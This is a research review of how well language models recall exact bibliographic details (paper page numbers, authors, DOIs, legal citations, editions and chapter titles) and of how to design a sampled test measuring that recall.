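A first page number in a large proceedings volume carries about 14 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, storing it takes about seven parameters. The first page numbers of 100 million papers would need about 700 million parameters, less than a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model. Large models therefore have room for page numbers, and if they fail to learn one, the more likely reason is that it was rarely repeated in the training data.

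Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for each useful one. Storage fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. The page numbers of a paper with 30 citations appear in a few dozen reference lists at most, some of which omit pages or sit behind paywalls, and nearly all the other training data is unrelated to the paper. On these figures, a model should recall very few page numbers for such papers.

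However, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when a special marker, similar to a website's domain name, preceded each useful passage. Models may likewise learn more from a bibliographic database with a recognizable format than from the same details scattered around the web, but the experiment used biographies, so this remains uncertain.

### Estimating exposure

Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so a tester has to estimate exposure from the closest substitute, counts in open collections. Kandpal and colleagues found that their five collections ranked trivia facts in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a count in one is a fair guide to the others. Counts may be a worse guide to a commercial model's exposure to books, if its developer trained on books that the open collections lack.

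For facts with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of mentions of the question's subject alone, or of the answer alone, no longer predicted accuracy. A tester should therefore count documents that contain both a paper's title and its page numbers. Even joint mentions are a rough measure. In a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. Joint mentions would probably be less reliable for numbers than for names, because a number like "33" can appear on a page for many unrelated reasons.

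Citation counts are much easier to get. Li compared them with how many of 140 models recognized each of the 345 computer scientists and found a rank correlation of 0.575. Low counts were a more reliable guide than high ones. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was familiar to more than 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 were familiar to fewer than a quarter. People associated with a widely used tool were recognized by many more models than their citations would suggest. Some counts were also wrong because the index OpenAlex had credited computer scientists with papers by namesakes in other sciences.

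Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, propose measuring a paper's impact by how well models remember it. They gave each of 17 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The correlation between memory and citations was positive for 15 of the models, but the combined correlation was only 0.15, so citation rank accounts for about 2% of the variation in memory rank. The model with the strongest correlation correctly answered 32% of questions about uncited papers and 42% of questions about papers with at least 500 citations.

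The test was too weak to show that citations are useless as a stand-in. The title question, as Shen and colleagues print it, contains the title, so a model can copy it. Two of the models refused more than 97% of questions. The citation counts date from May 2026, but the models' training data ended in 2024, before many of the citing papers existed.

Shen and colleagues emphasize that the correlation was higher for 2024 papers (0.19) than for 2023 papers (0.06), even though the newer papers had hardly any citations when training ended. They conclude that the models learned from other discussion of the papers. That may be right, but the difference between the years could easily be chance, since only 134 papers were from 2024. The combined correlation is also higher than the two years' average of about 0.09, probably because older papers had more time to gather both citations and mentions. Testers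 who use citations should count only those from before the training cutoff, compare papers of similar age, and use the counts only to sort papers into broad groups.

Page views did better in Li's data, with a correlation of 0.77 on 78 Wikidata questions, but they measure interest in a subject, not how often a model has seen each fact about it. Models got 30% of names and 26% of years right for obscure subjects, which had Wikipedia articles in one to five languages. For subjects with articles in at least 16 languages, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years right. Most mentions of a famous bridge repeat its name without saying when it opened, so page views are likely to overstate how often a model has seen a famous book's publication date. Page views are also unavailable for most papers, which have no Wikipedia article.

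For books, a tester could use the number of libraries that hold a copy to estimate how often a model has seen the work. Union catalogues, which combine the records of many libraries, often list editions separately, which no other stand-in for exposure does. But nobody seems to have compared holdings with what models recall. Holdings could mislead, because libraries keep many old reference works that few people discuss online, and academic libraries may own few copies of a popular paperback that fans often quote.

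### A sampling plan

For journal and conference papers, a workable sample has 700 works in seven strata.

| Stratum | Citations before the training cutoff | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10,000 or more | 100 |
| Well known | 1,000–9,999 | 100 |
| Moderately known | 100–999 | 100 |
| Little known | 10–99 | 100 |
| Nearly unknown | 0–9 | 100 |
| Published after the cutoff | None | 100 |
| Invented | None | 100 |

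With 100 works, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is enough to tell it from 70% but not from 55%. If a model gets none of the 100 page numbers right, its true rate is probably below 3%. Li found equal tiers wasteful because the easiest and hardest questions barely distinguished between models. In a bibliographic test, however, the most informative stratum depends on the field being tested, because Niimi found that models get titles right at much lower citation counts than venues or numbers. A tester can sensibly start with equal strata, then add works where accuracy on the field of interest drops fastest.

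The five citation strata should draw on the same venues and years. Papers from one volume of NeurIPS share a year, venue and volume number, so knowing the conference helps equally with all of them. Differences between strata are then more likely to come from exposure. No single volume has 100 papers with 10,000 citations, so the tester will need to pool several volumes or lower the top threshold. The sample should also cover several disciplines. In a small audit, Li found that each machine-learning researcher, including doctoral students with under 300 citations, was recognized by at least 43% of the models. A test that uses only AI papers will probably overstate how well models know the rest of the literature.

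Within each stratum, the tester should pick works at random from a catalogue. Asking a model to suggest obscure papers would repeat the problem Li had with GPT-5, and works the tester remembers are likely to be better known than average.

Works published after the cutoff give a practical check on the guess rate, because the model can't have stored their details. The tester needs to check that no earlier version was available, since a preprint can reveal the title and authors months before the paper has a volume and page numbers. Leaving a gap of several months after the cutoff is also safer, because the developer's stated date may be imprecise. These works are a good control for page numbers but a poor one for years, because a model with training data up to 2025 will seldom guess 2026. Its low score on their dates would underestimate how often it guesses an older paper's date correctly.

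The invented works need believable titles and authors, and the tester should search for each title to confirm that no real work has it. Any page number the model gives for an invented work is fabricated.

The results for each stratum should be reported separately. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of research on rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that common ways of evaluating models obscure their performance on such facts. An average over all 700 works would also obscure it, and would change if the tester added famous papers.

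## Which parts of a reference models recall exactly

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references it gave, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 17 described papers that don't exist. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) compared these references with citation counts, and the 2026 paper added a field-by-field analysis.

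Niimi expected GPT-4.1 to reproduce heavily cited papers more faithfully. To measure faithfulness, Niimi used a small language model to turn each generated record and its published counterpart into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and then calculated the cosine similarity between the two. Identical texts score 1. Across 81 of the real papers, similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75), and the fitted line was

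similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

A tenfold increase in citations therefore adds about 0.20 to the score. The trend is clear, but the score can stay high even when the details that a bibliographic test checks are wrong. One record with invented co-authors, a false venue, and false volume and page numbers still scored 0.798. Another, with the wrong title, year, volume, issue and pages, scored 0.914.

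Niimi also derived two thresholds. To find the lower one, Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the worst record in the sample became 0 and the best became 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve's midpoint is at ln(citations) = 4.51, or about 90 citations. Similarity there is halfway between that of the worst and best records, which doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 gets half the details right.

The upper threshold, at about 1,200 citations, is supposed to mark the point beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduces records almost word for word. Niimi based it on one paper, the least cited in the cluster with similarity near 1, which has 1,248 citations and a similarity of 0.996. The fitted line predicts a similarity of 0.76 at that citation count, so GPT-4.1 reproduced this record much more accurately than a typical one. All four faulty records that Niimi prints beside their corrections are above the threshold,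 with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations.

Niimi's averages are also evidence against near-perfect recall of well-cited papers. Each record scored 2 points if it was correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was invented. Records above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 and the rest averaged 0.725, which is consistent with groups of 49 and 51 records. Invented papers have no citations, so all 17 are presumably in the lower group. In that case, 12 of the 49 records in the upper group would be completely correct, compared with 3 of the 34 real papers in the lower group. Without the inventions, the lower group would average 1.09, and most of the gap between the groups would disappear.

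### The order of fields in Niimi's records

Niimi marked seven fields as right or wrong in each of the 68 partly correct records and compared the marks with citation counts.

| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.602 | Improves steadily from low citation counts |
| First author | 0.504 | Improves steadily from low citation counts |
| Co-authors | 0.567 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
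| Journal or conference | 0.373 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.305 | Erratic even at high counts |
| Volume | 0.252 | Erratic even at high counts |
| Year | 0.038 | No trend |

Niimi concludes that models memorize a record's title and first author first, then the co-authors and venue, and the volume and pages last. The patterns in the last column support this order better than the correlations do. A correlation shows how strongly a field's accuracy rises with citations, not how often the field is right, so a field that was right in every record would have no correlation.

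Titles appear somewhat more reliable than they are because Niimi decided whether a paper existed mainly by matching its title. A record with a badly wrong title would usually count as an invention and be left out of the field analysis.

The claim that years remain "essentially unlearned" is the weakest. In the first version of the study, Niimi wrote that partly wrong records tended to have the correct first author, year and title. Both statements describe the same 100 records. They can both be true if GPT-4.1 got the year right about equally often at every citation count, but then it had learned many of the years.

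Leaving out the 15 completely correct records also hides part of any trend with citation count, because all of them have the right year and about 12 are highly cited. If GPT-4.1 gave the right year in 30% of the partly wrong records, regardless of citation count, adding the correct records back would raise the figure to 47% above the median citation count and 36% below it.

The prompt may have hidden more of what GPT-4.1 knew. If its request for "recent" papers and its sample year of 2023 led GPT-4.1 to give later years, the effect would be strongest for older papers. Those are often the most cited, so the prompt could have caused wrong years for the papers GPT-4.1 knew best.

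The prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if unsure, although Niimi says that the prompt effectively disabled "I don't know" answers. The model seems to have left fields empty at least once, since one of its invented journal articles has no volume or page numbers. The prompt did rule out naming fewer than five papers. The field analysis marks each field only as correct or incorrect, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 left more fields empty for obscure papers, which would be a sign that it could recognize gaps in its recall.

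### Merged records

Some errors combine details from several real works. The most cited of Niimi's faulty records concerns generative adversarial networks, a method in which two neural networks compete to produce realistic data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published *Generative adversarial nets* at NeurIPS in 2014 and *Generative adversarial networks* in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with a 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM* called *Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives*.

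The opening words match the 2014 title and the journal matches the 2020 article. Niimi suggests that the subtitle reflects the wording of surveys on the topic. It may come specifically from *Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives*, a well-known 2013 survey with the same subtitle. The survey's first author, Yoshua Bengio, is the last author in the generated record.

A merged record is hard to score because the result depends on which real work the tester compares it with. Niimi compared it with the 2020 article, so the journal is right and the title is wrong. If the 2014 paper is used instead, the title is right up to the colon, but the journal is wrong. The tester should therefore record which work they used and note when a second work would explain the errors.

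Merging can also combine real parts into a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 about RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited *RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making*, by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real marketing researchers, "RFM and CLV" opens the title of a real 2005 article by other people, and the cited journal exists.

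Niimi compares merging to errors in Hopfield networks, a mathematical model of memory. Such a network stores each pattern as a low point in a landscape, and recall moves downhill from a partial cue to one of these points. If two patterns are very similar, their low points can merge into one that matches neither. Earlier work showed that attention, a central operation in language models, can be written as a step in a modern version of this network. Niimi presents the comparison as an analogy and supports it with only a handful of examples. A better test would use pairs of papers with equal citation counts, where only one paper in each pair has a title similar to another paper's, and check whether models make more errors on that one.

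### Audits of other models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten commercial models on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. One prompt asked for the most important papers on a topic and another for significant recent advances. Naser then searched three scholarly databases for each reference and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. He counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated.

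By this measure, the models hallucinated 74.1% of the references when prompted for recent work and 55.0% when prompted for important work. Every model did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. This supports the suspicion that Niimi's request for recent papers lowered GPT-4.1's scores, although Naser's test doesn't show which fields became less accurate.

The word "hallucinated" is misleading here because, as in Niimi's test, distorted records of real papers were much more common than pure inventions. A reference with a perfect title, half the authors and the wrong year would score about 70 and fail. Of the references that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and a model with web search classified 71 of the 75 it checked from that range as real papers. Only 6.0% of the failures resembled nothing in the databases.

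Naser's failure rates for individual models, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, cover more than free recall. About 42% of all references failed, which is lower than the rate for either free-recall prompt, so the total must include references from a third kind of prompt, in which the models chose from a list of real papers. Most of the ten models were small or mid-range, because Naser left out the largest systems and those specialized in reasoning.

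In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the authors, title and year of 50 publications on COVID-19 and asked for other details, including the DOI. The model left the DOI empty for 38 publications, although nothing in the prompt invited empty answers, and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs led nowhere and four led to other works.

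The model did best on publication type, which it got right for 35 of the 50 publications. But 30 of the 50 were articles, so answering "article" every time would have scored almost as well. For the full date, it usually gave 1 January of the year in the prompt. Its dates matched exactly about 10% of the time. A looser rule that accepted any date in the right year gave a score of 96%, but this measured copying from the prompt rather than recall.

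Boudourides also asked GPT-4.1 mini for up to 20 works that cite each publication. It named 53 works, for only 14 of the publications, and none matched the 638 listed in a commercial database. This is a weak test of memory for references, because lists of citing works exist mainly in databases and change all the time. The two citing works that Boudourides gives as examples also have DOIs that suggest they date from 2025 and 2026, probably too late for the model's training data. The result does show that a model can know a reference without knowing which works cite it.

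### Court citations

References to American court decisions are structured much like references to journal articles. "347 U.S. 483" means that the opinion in *Brown v. Board of Education* begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, the official series for Supreme Court decisions. Each decision also has a name, a court, a year and usually a named author, and lawyers repeat the volume and page number whenever they cite it.

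Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, ran the largest early test of this knowledge. They drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of federal court and put more than 800,000 questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all of which newer models have long since overtaken. They sorted fourteen tasks into three groups by expected difficulty:

- The easiest four asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion.
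- The middle four asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court, and for a quotation, a precedent that the opinion cites and the year in which a later decision overruled the case.
- The hardest six asked whether two cases agree, and for a case's facts, its path to the court, its later history, its central legal question and its holding, which is the legal rule it established.

On the nine tasks with an answer key, the pooled hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These rates combine very different questions. Some have only two possible answers, and the court that decided a case is obvious for any case in the *United States Reports*. Dahl and colleagues also counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so a model that declines to answer looks accurate. Subtracting errors and refusals from the total gives the share of questions that GPT-4 answered correctly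 without examples in the prompt.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case | 100% | 51.0% | 17.1% |
| Citation (volume, series and page) | 28.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Author of the opinion | 19.7% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| A precedent cited in the opinion | 7.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Accuracy on citations drops sharply for courts below the Supreme Court, but the published hallucination rates don't show this. GPT-4's rates were similar for the Supreme Court (62.1%) and district courts (61.0%) because it declined to answer 38.6% of the district court questions. When the prompt included three worked examples, the district court rate fell to 27.0%, but GPT-4 declined 72.9% of the questions and answered only about 0.1% correctly.

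The scores for authors are similar to those for citations, but they are much weaker evidence of exact knowledge because an author is easier to guess. The Supreme Court has had nine justices for most of its history, and the question gave the year, so a model that knew who was on the court could be right about 11% of the time by guessing. GPT-4 did less than twice as well as that. Guessing doesn't explain the 28.4% for citations, because a model has almost no chance of guessing a volume and page number. When the models guessed authors, they favored certain names. For example, Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean.

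Exposure probably explains most of the difference between courts. Within the Supreme Court, too, Dahl and colleagues found that three of the four models erred much less often on the most prominent tenth of cases, as measured by their place in the citation network. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases and least common for those from the 1950s and 1960s.

The models didn't reliably know the gist of these cases either. Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for holdings, so they asked each question twice with some randomness in the output and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. GPT-4's own statements of the holding contradicted each other for 60 of 100 Supreme Court cases and 83 of 100 cases from the courts of appeals. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, and the true error rate may be higher, because a model can make the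 same mistake twice.

Finally, Dahl and colleagues checked the models' calibration. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that matched the model's most likely answer, rather than asking the model to state its confidence. The average gap between this confidence and actual accuracy was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident, and GPT-4 was the third best calibrated even though it was the most accurate.

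The calibration gap also depended on which detail the model was asked for. On Supreme Court cases, GPT-4's gap was 0.443 for the opinion's author and 0.113 for the citation. It tended to name the same wrong justice repeatedly, while its wrong page numbers varied more between answers. A model can also be well calibrated when almost all its answers are wrong. PaLM 2's gap was only 0.004 on citations from the courts of appeals, where it got nearly every answer wrong and rarely gave the same one twice.

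### Newer legal tests

In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), current models still struggled to recover exact legal citations without looking them up. The benchmark uses 1,000 American judicial opinions, and its tasks include supplying citations, completing partial ones and finding errors in others.

Results from statutes show more clearly that accuracy falls as references become more detailed. *CLaw* (2025) tested whether models could identify provisions of Chinese law by article, paragraph and sub-paragraph. The best model on articles, Doubao-1.5-Pro, was right 58.8% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 was right 56.1% of the time. Averaged over all the models, accuracy for paragraphs was only about a third of accuracy for articles. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek-R1 three points behind Doubao on articles but nearly five points ahead on paragraphs.

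Extra training on legal text can make a model cite more without making it more reliable. *GRACE* (2026) tested two models on Canadian law without giving them the statutes. Qwen3-4B cited 9.8% of the sections used in the reference answers, and 74.3% of the sections it cited were among them. CLeAR-4B, a version fine-tuned for the task, cited 16.5% of the reference sections, but only 44.6% of its cited sections were among them. Both models are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little from their scores about what larger models know. The trade-off still matters for a bibliographic test, because counting only correct details would favor a model that guesses more.

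### Agreement and conflict over the order of fields

Most of the evidence on academic papers suggests that models recall titles most accurately and identifying numbers least accurately. Rao and Callison-Burch review earlier studies in which models generated references freely. In one, titles were the most accurate field, at 94% to 97%. In another, among references to papers that exist, accuracy was over 96% for titles and journals but only 16% to 20% for DOIs. Titles have an advantage in all such comparisons because researchers usually find the real paper by its title and can't score the other fields if that search fails.

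Studies disagree most about how well models recall authors. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) asked several models for references on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles, about 12,000 per model. It scored the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and authors were the least accurate field for every model, below even the DOI. Niimi, however, found that the first author was one of the earliest details GPT-4.1 learned.

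Much of this conflict may come from treating the authors as one field. A long author list leaves more room for error, and in Niimi's data the co-authors were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than 1,000 citations, even though the first author was often right. Rao and Callison-Burch's scores also fell by 11 points when they required every surname instead of just the first. It is harder to explain why authors ranked so low relative to DOIs, given how badly models did on DOIs elsewhere. Lenient scoring of empty DOIs could explain it, but models may also differ, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was much better at DOIs than the rest.

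The legal results conflict with the idea that numbers are inherently hard for models to recall. When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-4 gave the correct volume and page of a Supreme Court case more often than it gave the correct author of the opinion. With three examples, its accuracy on citations fell to 13.6%, below its score for authors, while GPT-3.5's rose to 35.7%, so the exact ranking is unstable. Still, a page number that lawyers write every time they cite a case seems much easier to learn than one that appears only in the reference lists of papers. This fits Niimi's explanation that the order of fields follows how often people write each detail down.

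If that explanation is right, the order of fields won't be the same for every kind of publication. A tester working with court decisions, medical articles or patents would need to establish the order again for each, scoring first authors separately from co-authors and counting empty fields separately from wrong ones. The year still doesn't fit the explanation, and none of these closed-book studies tested recall of a named paper's year without suggesting a year in the prompt.

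## Testing books by edition, chapter title and page number

No published study seems to have directly tested whether models can recall a book's chapter titles, page numbers or verse numbers without access to the book. Researchers have mostly tested recall of the text itself. Their results still help, because each kind of detail gets into a model in a different way. A novel's wording can change between editions, so the version a model produces shows which text it has stored. Chapter titles are printed together in the table of contents, but people seldom quote them. Page numbers are specific to one printing, and software that converts a book to plain text often drops them, so a model may store all of a book's words but none of its page numbers.

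### How much of a book a model can recite

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. For each book, they took a stretch of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

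p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, all the way through the book. A passage counted as memorized if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model has to give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% to reach it. On a novel published after the models' training ended, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³%, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

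A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorized continuation. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% for *The Alchemist* and 12.5% for *Beloved*. With a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage was 91% for *Harry Potter* and 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. This unevenness hardly shows in an average, since the same model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

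Llama 3.1 70B had trained on all 200 books but hadn't memorized all of them, so being in the training data wasn't enough. Coverage also differed between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 800 tokens of *Beloved* instead of 50, coverage rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%, so a model that fails on a short quotation may still have stored the passage.

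### A line from an older printing

Cooper and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 70B write out the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The shortest prompt that worked was "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few letters of the opening chapter. The model generated 50 tokens at a time from up to 3,000 tokens of preceding text, which soon consisted entirely of its own output. Apart from the prompt, the program supplied only a heading such as "CHAPTER TWO" whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

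One of the few differences, in the first chapter, looked like a fabrication but was the book's original wording. In the Books3 copy, the giant Hagrid says, "I'd best get this bike away." Llama wrote, "I'll be takin' Sirius his bike back." It produced this line however Cooper and colleagues configured the program, so they looked into it. The line appears in editions from before 2004. Later editions changed it because it didn't fit what subsequent books revealed about Sirius Black. Llama had reproduced a real text exactly, but the line still lowered its similarity score.

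The spelling also suggests that Llama had stored another edition. The model wrote "Mommy" where the Books3 copy has the British "Mummy", and an American printing from before 2004 could account for both differences. Llama's training data included the newer line at least once, in the Books3 copy, but may have included the older one more often. The program looked for the most probable continuation, so the experiment can't show whether Llama had also stored the newer line.

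The same study may contain a second case. With the same program, Llama reproduced the first 68% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", about 10,000 words, from its opening sentence. It wrote some numbers as numerals, such as "21" where the book has "twenty-one". Cooper and colleagues treat this as a formatting difference, but the essay first appeared in *The Atlantic*, and the model may have been following the magazine's text. Comparing the output with the original article would settle this.

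A model can memorize the rest of a book without memorizing the material that belongs to one edition. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely, but not the editor's foreword or the appendix in the Books3 copy. A question about a foreword therefore tests knowledge of a particular edition much better than a question about the novel.

### Recognizing a book without remembering its words

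The coverage measure needs a model's token probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold. An earlier test, name cloze, needs only the model's answers. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) took passages from novels that contained one character's name and no other names, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. People who tried the task got none right. Across 571 books, with 100 passages from each, GPT-4 gave the right name for an average of 6.8% of passages and ChatGPT for 2.5%. GPT-4 averaged about 24% on literature from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 2% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

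In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) repeated the test with open models on the same English passages and on 575 French books. The best open models averaged just under 1% in English. In French, the best was CamemBERT, an older and much smaller kind of model trained on French text. Even in its best genre, children's books, only 1% of its first answers were correct.

They also found that a model could score well without remembering any sentences. The main character was the right answer to 29.5% of the English questions, so a model that recognized every book and always named its main character would score more than four times GPT-4's average. The books are often easy to recognize, because the passages keep words such as "Muggles" and Hagrid's distinctive dialect. On *The Silmarillion*, J.R.R. Tolkien's history of an invented world, the right answer was "Melkor" eight times,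 but ChatGPT never gave that name. It answered "Aragorn" four times, although he is a hero of *The Lord of the Rings* and was never the right answer. These errors suggest that ChatGPT knew the gist of Tolkien's work rather than the exact passages.

The same problem affects *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the book on which nearly every model did best. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the book's fame, but Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, point out that "Alice" is the answer to an unusually large share of the original questions.

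As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten tokens of a passage and counted how many of the next ten it got right. They tried this on four novels and on an unpublished one, which they had translated from Chinese so that the model couldn't have seen it. ChatGPT scored 0.005 on the unpublished novel and 0.038 on the lowest-scoring of the others. It did worse on *The Silmarillion* than the book's name cloze score would predict, as expected if it had guessed some of the names correctly. Continuing the text is a better test of exact knowledge, but four novels are only enough for a pilot.

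Neither test can establish that a model was trained on a complete book. Zhang and colleagues followed OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, through its training. Its score on two copyrighted novels stayed fairly steady from early on, which suggests it was learning from excerpts around the web. Chang and colleagues likewise say their test measures a model's familiarity with a book and can't determine whether the book was in its training data.

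OWL separates recognition from recall more clearly. Srivastava and colleagues collected passages from 20 bestselling English novels and matched them with published translations in Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Sesotho and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation. GPT-4o's results on passages containing a character's name were as follows.

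| Task | English original | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the book and its author | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Supply the hidden name | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o can't have memorized a translation that didn't exist when it was trained, so when it names the novel from a passage in Sesotho, it must be recognizing the characters or the story. The answer is an exact title, but a bestseller's title is repeated so widely that the task mainly measures gist knowledge. Much of the recognition depends on characters' names. Hiding them cut the models' average accuracy from 63.8% to 33.6% in English and from 36.5% to 6.7% in the new translations. When models failed to name the book, they sometimes gave the right author but the wrong title, such as another *Harry Potter* novel.

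Supplying the name is closer to a test of exact knowledge, especially because Srivastava and colleagues balanced the answers so that a single character made up fewer of them. Models can still guess, and some of their wrong answers were other characters from the same book. On novels published in 2024, which the models probably hadn't seen, accuracy was close to zero on both tasks. A third task asked models to continue a passage, but its scoring gave partial credit for similar wording, so a high score wouldn't prove exact recall.

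### Chapter titles and other lists

A model that can recite a chapter may also be able to recite its title, but a tester can't assume so. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama with "Chapter ONE" and "THE BOY", it completed the title as "THE BOY WHO LIVED" and went on to the first line of *Harry Potter*, though this is the opening chapter of one of the world's most discussed novels. In the Coates essay, Llama reproduced the text almost perfectly but left out the section headings. Some copies of a text may lack headings, or a model may learn them separately from the text.

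The closest thing to a test of chapter titles is Li's test of puzzle titles from Hackergame, an annual computer security contest at the University of Science and Technology of China. The puzzles have odd, often humorous Chinese titles. Like chapter titles, these appear together in official lists, and knowing the contest's subject doesn't help anyone guess them. Li asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2026 to name each year's puzzles, then checked their answers against the organizers' records.

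GPT-4o, released in May 2024, correctly identified the university and the format of the contest. When asked for the puzzles, it gave the same invented list for every year from 2015 to 2023, including "Hello World", "Maze" and "Calculator". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, named about nineteen real puzzles from 2023. Li concludes that some change in training during those nine months introduced the titles. But the two models come from different companies, so the difference may be due to the companies' choice of training data rather than the date.

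Two later models got different facts right. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model that correctly dated the first contest to 2014, but it invented the puzzle titles. Claude Opus 4.7 gave mostly real titles but dated the first contest to 2018. This difference supports Li's view that models store a basic fact about a subject separately from its details. A tester shouldn't infer that a model will get a book's chapter titles right because it gets the publication date right, or the reverse.

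Li's examples also raise two scoring problems that would come up with chapter titles. Some models listed real puzzles under the wrong year, just as a model might give a real chapter title the wrong number. The tester can give partial credit by scoring whether a title is in the book separately from whether it's in the right position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave many titles in English, which shows that it knew what they meant but not that it could reproduce the Chinese. For a translated book, the answer key should specify which language counts as exact.

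### Page numbers, verse numbers and the order of passages

The text of an e-book flows to fit the screen, so its pages aren't fixed. When Cooper and colleagues examined the passages that models could continue, they often found lists of numbers left over from the conversion of e-books to plain text. They excluded these lists from their claims because a model can continue 141, 142, 143 without having memorized anything. The lists also don't connect each number to the words on its page. Models probably have to learn that connection from scans that keep the page numbers, or from scholarly works that quote a passage and cite its page.

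Models can get page numbers wrong even when the text is available to them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a system that answered questions about scholarly articles cited page 13 of a ten-page article. This shows that a plausible page number may have no connection to the document, although it wasn't a test of memory.

The order of two passages is a much coarser measure of position than a page number. *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) gave models two short passages from a book and asked which came first. The test used about 36,000 pairs from nine books, chosen because they had only recently entered the public domain and the models had probably not seen them. Without access to the text, the models were right 49% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a relevant excerpt in the prompt,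 the best model reached 95%.

Pink and colleagues also tested 155 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* about a week earlier on average. These readers put two 50-word passages in the right order 64% of the time, and 76% of the time when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart. The increase suggests that they partly relied on the plot, since distant events are easier to put in order. The task therefore tests a mix of exact and gist knowledge, and guessing gives the right answer half the time.

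Further training on the books didn't improve the scores of two small models. Pink and colleagues take this as evidence that models' parameters don't support this kind of memory. But they didn't test a book that a model could already recite. Llama 3.1 70B can write out *Harry Potter* from beginning to end, so it must have stored something about the book's order, but it might still fail to identify which of two passages comes first. Running the order test on that book would show whether the model can use the order it follows when reciting to compare passages.

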